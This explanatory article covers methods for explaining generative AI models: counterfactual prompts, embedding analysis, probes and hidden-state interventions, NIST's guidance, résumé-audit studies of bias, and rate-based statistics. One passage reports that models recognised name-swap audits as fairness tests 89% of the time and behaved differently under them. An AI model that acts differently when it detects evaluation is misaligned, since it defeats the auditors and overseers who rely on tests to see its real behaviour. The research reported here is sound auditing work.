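# Explaining generative AI models with embedding analysis and counterfactual prompts, and validating the results

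## What is being explained, and who asks for it

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to an input, called the prompt. Its developers fit a very large set of numbers, the weights, to training data instead of writing rules for its behavior. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why the model helps with one request and refuses another. Explaining a model means finding which features of the input and which internal computations produce its behavior, and stating the finding in a form that someone else can check.

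Counterfactual prompting explains a model from the outside. An analyst runs a prompt, changes one thing in it, runs it again and compares the results. Embedding analysis examines the vectors, long lists of numbers, that a model computes from its input. Both methods come from machine-learning research, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names both in AI 600-1, the 2024 generative AI volume, or "profile", of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

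### From a prompt to the next word

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has five tokens, one per word. Each token has a number, which only marks its place in the vocabulary.

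The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that represents it. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives example sizes of about 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 768 numbers for each embedding. A model of that size keeps a table of about 50,000 rows and looks up one row per token. Training presumably places similar tokens close together, which is why distances between embeddings are worth measuring. In the design the paper describes, the model also adds a fixed vector for each position to preserve word order. At this stage, the row for "capital" is the same whether the sentence is about Germany or a bank's balance sheet.

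Context enters in the layers. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes the five vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector for that token position after layer $\ell$. The MHA term comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, so the vector at "is" comes to carry some information about "capital" and "Germany". The FFN term comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Five tokens with 768 numbers each make 3,840 numbers after every layer. An analyst who has the weights can record all of them, but they have no labels.

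After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into $p$, a list with one probability for each token in the vocabulary:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A competent model gives "Berlin" a high probability. Some of the remaining probability goes to words like "a" or "located", which would continue the sentence differently.

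So far there is a list of probabilities and no answer. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This draw, called sampling, is what turns a predictor into a generator. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the probability of a whole text as the product of its steps. With $t_1$ for the first token, $t_2$ for the second and so on, that is

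$$P(\text{text}) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times P(t_3 \mid t_1, t_2) \times \cdots$$

Generating a 200-token answer takes 200 random draws, one for each token. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

### A rate, and usually not a single answer

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and 30 out of 100 samples for one application recommend rejection. An explanation of why one of those 30 runs recommended rejection must also account for the other 70, which had exactly the same input but did not. The prompt and the model together determine the behavior rate, which is the share of repeated samples that show the behavior (here about 0.3), so the rate is usually the thing to explain.

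Ignoring this leads to false findings. If an auditor compares one output from the original prompt with one from an edited prompt, and the edit has no effect, the two outputs will still differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The auditor would therefore report an effect for about four in ten such edits.

One exception arises because an operator can often set the software to take the most probable token every time. A single output then describes that setting fairly well, though customers may be using a different one. Another exception is a dispute about one sentence that the model wrote about a real person, but even then it is useful to ask how probable that sentence was and what made it so. Image generators start from random numbers, so rates matter for them too.

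Calculating a rate requires a rule for deciding which outputs count. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) use a classifier, a second program that judges whether an output shows the characteristic under study, and explicitly assume that a good enough one exists. A keyword search might be enough to detect "recommends rejection", but the assumption is much stronger for "sounds condescending". Any mistakes the classifier makes carry over into the explanation.

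### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose next that the rejection rate rises when only the name on the application changes, from Thomas to Anna. This answers the question of what in the prompt drives the behavior. Goethals and colleagues deliberately limit their method to that question, and they coined the name "prompt-counterfactual explanations" because researchers already use "counterfactual explanation" in many senses. The answer is causal because the analyst changed the name and the rate rose. But it doesn't show what the name represented in the model. The two names differ in gender, in how often they appear in the training data, and in what kinds of text they appear.

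To test whether the model represents an applicant's gender, an analyst with access to the hidden states could train a probe, a small classifier, to predict gender from them. If the probe succeeds on applications it was not trained on, the hidden states probably contain that information. But they can contain it without it affecting the recommendation. For example, the model may encode gender in order to choose between "he" and "she" later in its summary.

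Testing whether the model uses the information it represents requires another experiment. The analyst keeps the prompt the same, changes the hidden state so that it indicates the other gender, and measures the rejection rate again. Researchers call this an intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it, which requires comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's behavior under intervention. In the hiring example, a successful probe alone would not justify saying that the model discriminates by gender. The name test alone would justify a complaint about the system, but would not show that gender was the reason.

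What an auditor can examine depends on their access. A customer of a commercial chatbot can send prompts and collect samples of its output. Some companies also sell an embeddings service, which returns one vector for a whole text. That vector often comes from a separate model built for search and comparison, in which case it is evidence about that model and only weak evidence about the chatbot. Studying hidden states normally requires the model's weights, which the developer has and anyone can download if the developer publishes them.

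| Method | Question it addresses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts | What in the prompt drives the behavior | Sampling only |
| Occlusion (deleting parts of the prompt) | What in the prompt drives the behavior | Sampling only |
| Surrogate models | What in the prompt drives the behavior, approximately | Sampling only, in large amounts |
| Gradient-based attributions | What in the prompt drives the behavior, approximately | Full weights |
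| Similarity between embeddings | What the model that made the embeddings represents | Embeddings service or full weights |
| Probes | What the model that made the embeddings represents | Embeddings service for whole texts, full weights for hidden states |
| Interventions on hidden states | Whether the model uses what it represents | Full weights |

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince a human reader but may not be faithful.

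They invent a system to show that an explanation can help users without describing how the model works. The system explains each output with a heat map, which colors the input words it marks as important. The map highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible and distrust it when the map looks silly, and they make better decisions as a result, even though the map is unrelated to how the model works. A company that tested this system on its users would correctly find that the explanations help, but would learn nothing about the model.

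Jacovi and Goldberg do not want people to rate the faithfulness of explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that compare an explanation with the reasons a human annotator would give, because a model may reach even a correct answer in a way no human would. In one of their examples, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

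An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than demand perfection. This suits an audit well, because someone can test a claim such as "this explanation holds for English-language applications to this version of the model" and later restrict it if it fails on other applications.

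Generative models make the problem worse because they write fluent explanations of themselves on request. NIST calls false content that a model presents confidently "confabulation", and warns that outputs may include "confabulated logic or citations" that appear to justify an answer. If the screening model adds that it rejected the applicant for lack of experience, that explanation is also sampled text, and its fluency is not evidence of whether it faithfully describes why the model rejected the applicant.

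### What NIST asks for

NIST belongs to the US Department of Commerce and develops measurements and standards. It published the general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and the generative AI profile in July 2024. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and the profile attaches suggested actions to them. Under the heading Measure 2.9, NIST wants the AI model "explained, validated, and documented", and wants people to interpret the system's output in its context. The action numbered MS-2.9-001 then suggests that organizations apply and document explanation results "such as" five kinds:

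- analysis of embeddings
- counterfactual prompts
- gradient-based attributions
- model compression or surrogate models
- occlusion or term reduction

The words "such as" show that these are examples, not a required set. The entry doesn't include a procedure for any of them or a threshold for a good result.

Gradient-based attribution uses the model's weights to score each token by how strongly a tiny change in its embedding would change the probability of a chosen output. Because the scores cover only tiny changes, they may not predict the effect of replacing a whole word, which is a large change.

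A surrogate model is a small, readable model, such as a decision tree, that an analyst fits to imitate the large one. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term fidelity for how often the two agree. A surrogate may agree often and still reach the same outputs by different steps.

Occlusion removes parts of the input and records whether the output changes. It amounts to counterfactual prompting with deletion as the only edit. A deletion may leave a broken sentence, and the output may then change because the sentence is broken rather than because of the missing content.

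NIST lists confabulation as the risk that MS-2.9-001 addresses, without giving a reason. The most likely link is the warning about confabulated justifications, but the link is loose because none of the five methods establishes whether an answer is true. They concern why the model produced the answer, so an auditor who wants to catch false answers also has to check them against the facts. Action MG-3.2-001 in the same profile, on monitoring pre-trained models, gives nearly the same list, with word clouds added, but names the risk as harmful bias and homogenization. NIST therefore seems to regard these methods as general-purpose.

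### The standing of the request

The profile is voluntary, and NIST is revising the framework it is based on. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026, and in August the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the new version as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Explanation methods are not on that list, so Measure 2.9 may well survive. The Playbook, a companion that includes tests for explanations, will be updated after the framework is revised, according to its chapter on measurement, NIST's *Measure*.

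According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. A search for the new version may therefore need to include both terms.

In Texas the voluntary profile has some legal weight. Chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can sue under the chapter, and must first give the company 60 days' notice to cure the violation. Civil penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured. However, a defendant is not liable if it discovered the violation through an internal review process and substantially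 complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework for AI risk. The statute does not mention explanation methods, and a company could probably comply substantially without using all five. But after a complaint, the attorney general may demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations, and documented explanation results can supply some of both.

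## Writing counterfactual prompts

An auditor usually starts by editing the prompt. The technique is older than today's generative models. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this one identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. The applicant can use it without knowing how the bank's software works.

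### The smallest change that flips a decision

Many changes might have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues look for the "closest possible world", the smallest change that is enough, and write the search as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ is an edited copy, $f$ is the model's score and $y'$ is the score the applicant wanted. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the distance $d$ penalizes large edits. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to $y'$.

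A counterfactual can be close to the original input and still be impossible. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student has. The distance measure had counted a one-point change in grade average the same as a one-point change in test score. Dividing each variable by its spread brought the grades back into a normal range. Edited prompts can likewise become text that no user would write.

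For the Black students in this test, the restricted search always changed race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged cannot show that a model's predictions don't depend on race, because it describes only some of the facts behind a decision. For example, if an auditor finds that two more years of experience would reverse a rejection, the applicant's name may still have affected the decision.

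For text, Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, had defined a similar explanation in 2014. Their classifier sorts web pages so that advertisers can avoid objectionable ones. An explanation is a set of words $E$ in a document $D$ such that removing all of them changes the class $C$, while removing only some of them does not:

$$C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D), \qquad C(D \setminus E') = C(D) \;\text{ for every } E' \subsetneq E$$

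A set with this property is irreducible, but it need not be the shortest one, and a document can have many. Removing "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" stopped one page from being classified as adult content. Adult sites often greet visitors on a first page that asks them to confirm their age, which would explain the seemingly odd inclusion of "welcome".

Their classifier uses word counts and ignores word order. Removing a word sets one count to zero, and the classifier handles the result like any other page. A language model reads the words in order, so it does not handle a page with a word removed like any other page.

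### Adapting the idea to generated text

Goethals and colleagues give four reasons why the classical definition does not carry over directly to generative models. The output is a text, with no single decision to flip. The input is a sequence whose structure matters, whereas most older methods assume an unordered set of features. An analyst must also choose what to substitute for each removed piece, and different choices can produce different explanations. Finally, the output may change between runs even if the prompt stays the same.

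One solution is to treat the model and the classifier that judges its outputs as one system with a single score. The analyst chooses pieces of the prompt, usually words or sentences, and replaces them with underscores. The system runs each masked version several times. An explanation is an irreducible set of pieces whose masking moves the score across a chosen threshold.

In their example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, receives the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. A sentiment classifier rates most of the stories negative, but some positive. When the word "horrible" is removed, the average sentiment score over 100 runs rises above zero, so "horrible" is an explanation if the threshold is zero. But many of the new stories are still negative. If the analyst had wanted very negative stories to be rare, the search might have returned a different explanation or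 none, so a result means little without its threshold.

Some researchers use the word "counterfactual" only when asking whether a particular run would have ended differently with an edited input. If the hiring model rejected Anna's application in one run, comparing the rejection rates for two names shows how an intervention on the name changes the odds, but not whether that run would have ended differently. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that an analyst who wants to know this must infer the random draws behind the observed output and reuse them with the edited input. Existing methods do this token by token, which always makes the observed token more probable. In one of their examples, a model playing a text game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the edited scene, option 2 means facing a lion, but the token-level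 method still makes option 2 more probable. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, which here is caution. Goethals and colleagues compare rates, so their explanations concern interventions.

### The PCE-1 search

PCE-1, the algorithm that Goethals and colleagues propose, works as follows when the pieces are words:

1. Generate several outputs from the original prompt, classify them and combine the results into one score. If the score does not exceed the threshold, stop, because there is no behavior to explain.
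2. Mask one word, generate new outputs and record the new score. Repeat this for every word.
3. Keep each word whose masking alone brings the score below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining words into sets. Test small sets first and, among sets of the same size, start with words that had low scores in step 2.
5. Keep each set that brings the score below the threshold, and discard all larger sets that contain it. Stop after a chosen number of explanations or when time runs out.

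In one case study, two small open-weight models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, wrote news articles from headlines. The classifier PoliticalBiasBERT labeled each article left, center or right. The researchers took 10 samples per prompt, set the threshold at 5 right-leaning articles out of 10, and allowed up to five explanations and 60 seconds per headline.

Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model generated 8 right-leaning articles out of 10. With LLaMA, masking "RFK" reduced the number to 3, and so did masking "accusation" and "after" together. With OLMo, masking "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced it to 0, and masking "challenges" or "to" reduced it to 1.

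Unlike "Trump", the word "to" is not an intuitive explanation for political slant. Across the headlines explained for OLMo, the algorithm found an average of 4.77 explanations out of a possible five, and nearly all were single words. When almost any word can serve as an explanation, the underscores that replace it are a plausible cause of the change, perhaps because they make the prompt look less like a headline. An auditor could check this by inserting underscores between words without removing anything. With only 10 samples, chance also plays a part, and some of the listed explanations left the score at exactly 5 out of 10, which the published algorithm would have rejected.

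The list of words had some predictive value for new headlines, even if individual entries are doubtful. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their use in prompts, and picked the 100 unseen headlines that contained the most of them. OLMo's articles leaned right for 49.8% of these headlines, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines.

The number of generations grows quickly as the search moves from single words to larger sets. For a 20-word prompt with 10 samples per test, testing every word takes 200 generations. Testing all 190 pairs takes another 1,900, and testing all 1,140 sets of three would take 11,400. Step 3 rules out some of these combinations. If four words already work alone, only 120 pairs remain. For a 600-word résumé, testing all pairs of words would take about 1.8 million generations. Dividing the résumé into 30 lines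 reduces this to 300 generations for single lines and 4,350 for pairs, and the auditor can then search for words within the lines that matter.

### Choosing an edit

Masking is one of several ways to edit a prompt. Each can change something besides its target, so each needs a comparison edit that has the same side effect.

| Edit | Example in a hiring prompt | What else may change | Useful comparison |
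|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the applicant's name | Grammar and length; a nameless application is unusual | Delete another detail of similar length |
| Mask | Replace the name with underscores | The prompt now shows that something is hidden | Mask an irrelevant detail |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reason for leaving a job | Tone, length and emphasis | Paraphrase another sentence |
| Substitute | Replace Thomas with Anna | Everything else that differs between the names | Swap two names from the same group |
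| Add | Insert a line about a college club | Length, and other associations of the club | Add a neutral line of similar length |

Paraphrasing a prompt can change the model's output even when the meaning stays roughly the same. When Goethals and colleagues replaced the 20 suspect words in their headlines with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share of right-leaning articles fell from 49.8% to 31.4%, which is lower than for the random headlines. They did not replace other words in the same headlines for comparison, so part of the fall may come from rewording in general.

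Their test on story prompts included such a comparison. The original prompts had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences the algorithm identified lowered it to 0.28, and paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop occurred even with random choices. The comparison is imperfect because 31.6% of the randomly chosen sentences were also in the explanations. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the paraphrases, and Goethals and colleagues note that chat models tend toward a positive tone.

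It is also easy to change two things at once without noticing. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe such an error in their own data. They had models rate job applications from 1 to 5 under different names, and repeated part of the test with reworded instructions. In that part, the applications under Black names were weaker, having averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. This made the new wording seem to produce a gap of 0.32 points against Black names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. A table of which application went with which name would expose this kind of error before anyone interprets the gap.

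### A résumé audit that swaps names

Economists sent employers fictitious applications under names typical of Black or white Americans and counted the callbacks long before anyone tested language models this way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this design with 14 language models. They matched each of about 6,000 real job postings with four pairs of candidate profiles, where the two profiles in each pair differed only in the name, and told the model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone screen. The software always took the most probable token, so each profile received one answer, and the callback rate is the share of applications that received a "yes" rather than of repeated samples.

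GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large US employers. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the gaps for the other four were too small to distinguish from zero. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favor of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favor of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, then to almost zero in GPT-5.4-mini. An audit therefore needs to report the exact model version it tested.

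These gaps show that the decision depended on the name, but not necessarily on race, because a name "rarely points to one clean attribute" (*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, 2026). Names also suggest social class and differ in how foreign they seem. When *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models assign a socioeconomic status to a person of a given race, many chose lower class more often for Black people. Class can also affect decisions when no name is given. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models changed how urgently they rated identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status, though a ZIP code alone reliably affected only one of them. Part of an apparent race gap between names could therefore be due to class.

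Using many names reduces the risk that one unusual name drives the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women within a racial group the same surname so that surnames don't affect gender comparisons. However, using many names doesn't remove associations that most names in a group share. To separate race from class, an auditor can vary both, for example by combining each name with a résumé line that suggests a wealthy or a poor background. If the gap between names disappears once the background is explicit, class probably contributed to it.

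Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five 2026 models the same application under four names and had them rank the candidates, with ties allowed. The models tied the candidates every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models treat race with special caution. When asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like an audit, that share fell to 2% and the ties disappeared.

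Even with this disguise, none of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models did favor the candidate listed first, and the estimated effect was larger than that of any demographic group in the rankings, though not reliably so. If an audit always listed Thomas before Anna, this order effect could be mistaken for a preference for men.

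### Adding realistic context

A short, simple prompt makes the cause of a change in the output easier to identify, but it may leave out the conditions under which the bias appears. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real résumés from the IT sector, changing the name and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With the simple prompt, the racial gaps in interview recommendations were about 2 percentage points or less.

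The researchers then added details of a real employer, such as Meta's name, the job locations and text about company culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. These commercial models no longer showed a measurable gap when the prompt also asked for brief reasoning before the answer. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gap back. Averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, race or gender gaps across the study reached 12 points, and all favored Black or female candidates.

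Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's text contributed to the gaps. They deleted those phrases and reran the test, and the gaps stayed about the same size. This is a good use of a counterfactual prompt because the explanation was plausible and predicted that the edit would shrink the gaps, which it did not.

The newer audits don't contradict these results, because they used different models and prompts with less context. Gao and colleagues gave only the employer, job title, location and date, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. Neither added text on company culture or a quota. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps they found are not estimates for current models, but the sensitivity to context carries over. An auditor should therefore start from the complete prompt that the deployed system uses, including its instructions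 and the job description, and change only the name.

Removing names from applications may not hide applicants' demographic identity. Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. They compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white institutions in the same two cities. Models favored candidates with the Howard or Morehouse line. Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, which could also explain the preference even though the cities were matched. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models can also infer demographic identity from the prose of de-identified résumés.

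### Editing the hidden states instead

Karvonen and Marks also tried to reduce the gaps from inside the open-weight models. On a separate set of synthetic decision scenarios, they averaged a model's hidden states for inputs that signaled Black people and for inputs that signaled white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ in the space of hidden states. They also computed $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the software then replaces each hidden state $v$ with

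$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

The term $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along $u$. The edit sets this to the same neutral value $b$ in every hidden state, whichever name is on the résumé. They did the same for gender and applied both edits at every token position and layer.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to compute the direction. This suggests that the college line affected the decision partly through the same internal signal as race, which the prompt edit alone could not show. But they computed the direction largely from names, so it may include some of the names' class associations.

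General ability suffered little in most cases. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B, the worst affected of four models, lost 3.7. Hiring decisions changed more. In the realistic setting, the average acceptance rate of Gemma-3 12B rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The correction of bias is unlikely to explain most of this rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to it. With equal numbers in each group, closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher group's would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient toward everyone, so anyone who uses this method should check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap.

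### How far a prompt edit reaches

A prompt edit shows what the output depends on only for prompts close to the original. That range can be small, as with the hiring gaps that appeared or disappeared depending on the company description. The method is also poorly suited to explaining a model's default behavior. If a model leans right whatever the headline, no edit will bring the score below the threshold, and the search will find no explanation. LLaMA wrote 10 right-leaning articles out of 10 from a headline about the Israeli government closing Al Jazeera's channel, and Goethals and colleagues found no explanation for it. The model itself may be the source of the slant, or the search may have run out of time, since it was limited to 60 seconds.

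As with Thomas and Anna, editing a prompt does not show how the model gets from input to output internally. Choosing a remedy is a separate problem. Deleting "horrible" makes the dog stories more positive, but the user asked for a horrible story. Deleting names from résumés leaves the colleges in place. After the operator makes a change, the auditor has to rerun the comparison on the changed system.

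## Measuring whether a prompt edit changed the behavior

When Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model, explains a particular 50-line animation script, it usually misstates the range of a random-number function. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model's explanation gives the range as 2 to 9. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parameter names cause this mistake by renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and leaving the rest of the script unchanged.

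As in the hiring example, the outputs from one run of each version could have differed by chance alone. Single runs can also hide a real effect. Renaming the parameters to `upper` and `lower` cut the error rate from 87% to 57%, but a single rerun would still have contained the mistake more than half the time.

### Comparing two rates

A sound comparison starts with a written yes-or-no question that defines the behavior and that a scorer can answer from one response. The auditor then samples the same number of responses to the original and edited prompts with the same settings, scores each response and compares how often the behavior appears. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The mistake appeared in 26 responses to the original script and 1 response to the renamed one.

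Thirty samples give only an estimate of each rate, so the auditor should report an interval as well. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of samples and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives intervals of about 70 to 95% for the original script and 1 to 17% for the renamed one. Combining the two intervals with a standard method gives a drop of 62 to 92 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

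The more familiar textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly here. For 1 in 30 it gives −3 to 10%, and for 0 in 30 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated data with known rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

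Suppose a behavior appears in 8 of 10 samples before an edit and in 4 of 10 after it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, or p-value, of a split at least this uneven if the 12 occurrences were distributed at random among the 20 samples. Here it is about 0.17. The confidence interval for the drop runs from −2 to 67 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one. With 30 samples per prompt, the same rates would give a p-value of about 0.003. Small effects take far more data to detect. An auditor needs about 290 samples per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%.

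Taking more samples from one prompt makes the result more precise for that prompt only. If an auditor takes 30 samples for each of 20 résumés, treating the 600 outputs as independent would overstate the evidence about résumés in general. The auditor can avoid this by computing the effect for each résumé and then comparing the 20 effects.

### What the other edits showed

The drop after renaming does not show which feature of the names matters, but several more edits narrowed it down. The intervals below are calculated from the reported rates and 30 responses per edit.

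| Edit | Responses with the mistake | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 70–95% |
| Rename to `a`, `b` | 3% | 1–17% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% | 7–34% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% | 2–21% |
| Rename to `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% | 3–26% |
| Rename to `range`, `offset` | 20% | 10–37% |
| Rename to `upper`, `lower` | 57% | 39–73% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 79–98% |
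| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | 56–86% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% | 27–61% |

Names that suggest the two ends of a range seem to cause the mistake. Changing either name prevents most of the errors, so the pair matters more than either word alone. The surrounding code has little or no effect. The renamings with low error rates can't be ranked because their intervals overlap too much.

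The investigation lists the request to find bugs under "refuted" hypotheses, because the mistake still occurred often enough that reluctance to criticize the code is unlikely to be the main cause. But the request does help, since the mistake's rate fell from 26 in 30 to 13 in 30, which is well beyond chance. The effect of the comment is uncertain, since 22 in 30 is compatible with no change. An auditor should therefore report the rates along with any verdict.

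### Automating the investigation

Karvonen and colleagues produced this investigation with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline in which language models do most of the auditor's work:

1. The model under study answers a large set of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. It also writes the yes-or-no question for scoring, which then stays fixed.
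3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and a fresh batch of responses. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores every response.
4. A judge model rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation needs at least 8 to enter the evaluation data.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in API fees. A lighter version, with fewer experiments and 10 responses to estimate each rate, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study.

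Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured outcomes as ground truth, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They later use the outcomes to test interpretability tools and to train models to predict their own behavior. For these purposes, they turn experiments into claims that an edit changes a behavior rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between the thresholds reduces mislabeling but doesn't eliminate it. With 30 samples per prompt and a rate near 50%, a measured change of 15 points is compatible with a true change of about 40.

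Filters then remove claims that would make poor test items. One removes edits that changed several things at once, which can happen by accident in a long transcript. Another has an agent redo each edit from a description of its intent, and drops the claim if the result does not recur. A third removes claims with vague mechanisms. For example, the name of a story's protagonist might change from Sarah to Anna after almost any small edit, so listing the edits that changed it would explain very little. For Gemma, filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

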